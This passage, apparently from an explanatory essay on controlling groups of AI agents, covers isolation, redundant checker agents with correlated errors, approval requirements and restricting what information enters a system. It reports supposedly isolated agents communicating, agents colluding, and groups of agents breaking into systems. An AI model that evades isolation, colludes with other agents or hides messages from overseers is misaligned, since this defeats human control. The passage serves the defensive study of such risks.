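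If the forbidden ability appears, the designer can try to keep the agents apart, but this works only if they are actually separated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes supposedly isolated agents that communicated with one another.

Extra agents that check the others' work can help, provided they do not all make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and their errors are independent, all three miss the same action once in 1,000 cases. If they are copies of one model and overlook exactly the same things, all three miss it once in ten. Hyland and colleagues warn that shared training data and tools can make agents fail together in this way, and that groups of agents may break into systems that none could enter alone.

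Some researchers argue that no one should rely on a single kind of limit on AI agents. They would separate knowledge from authority, so that an agent able to plan a payment cannot make it, and would require another agent or a person to approve anything risky. They do not claim that this removes the danger, but they think it turns the unfamiliar problem of controlling one very capable system into problems of supervision and collusion, which firms and governments have long experience of managing. That experience is only partly reassuring, because people in firms do collude, and they work far more slowly than AI agents.

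Drexler's proposal to restrict what enters a system deals better with hidden communication, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. If the firm keeps bank details out of the whole system, rather than giving them to one supposedly isolated agent, no message between agents can reveal them. The agents could then plan routes and write to customers, but someone else would have to issue the refunds.
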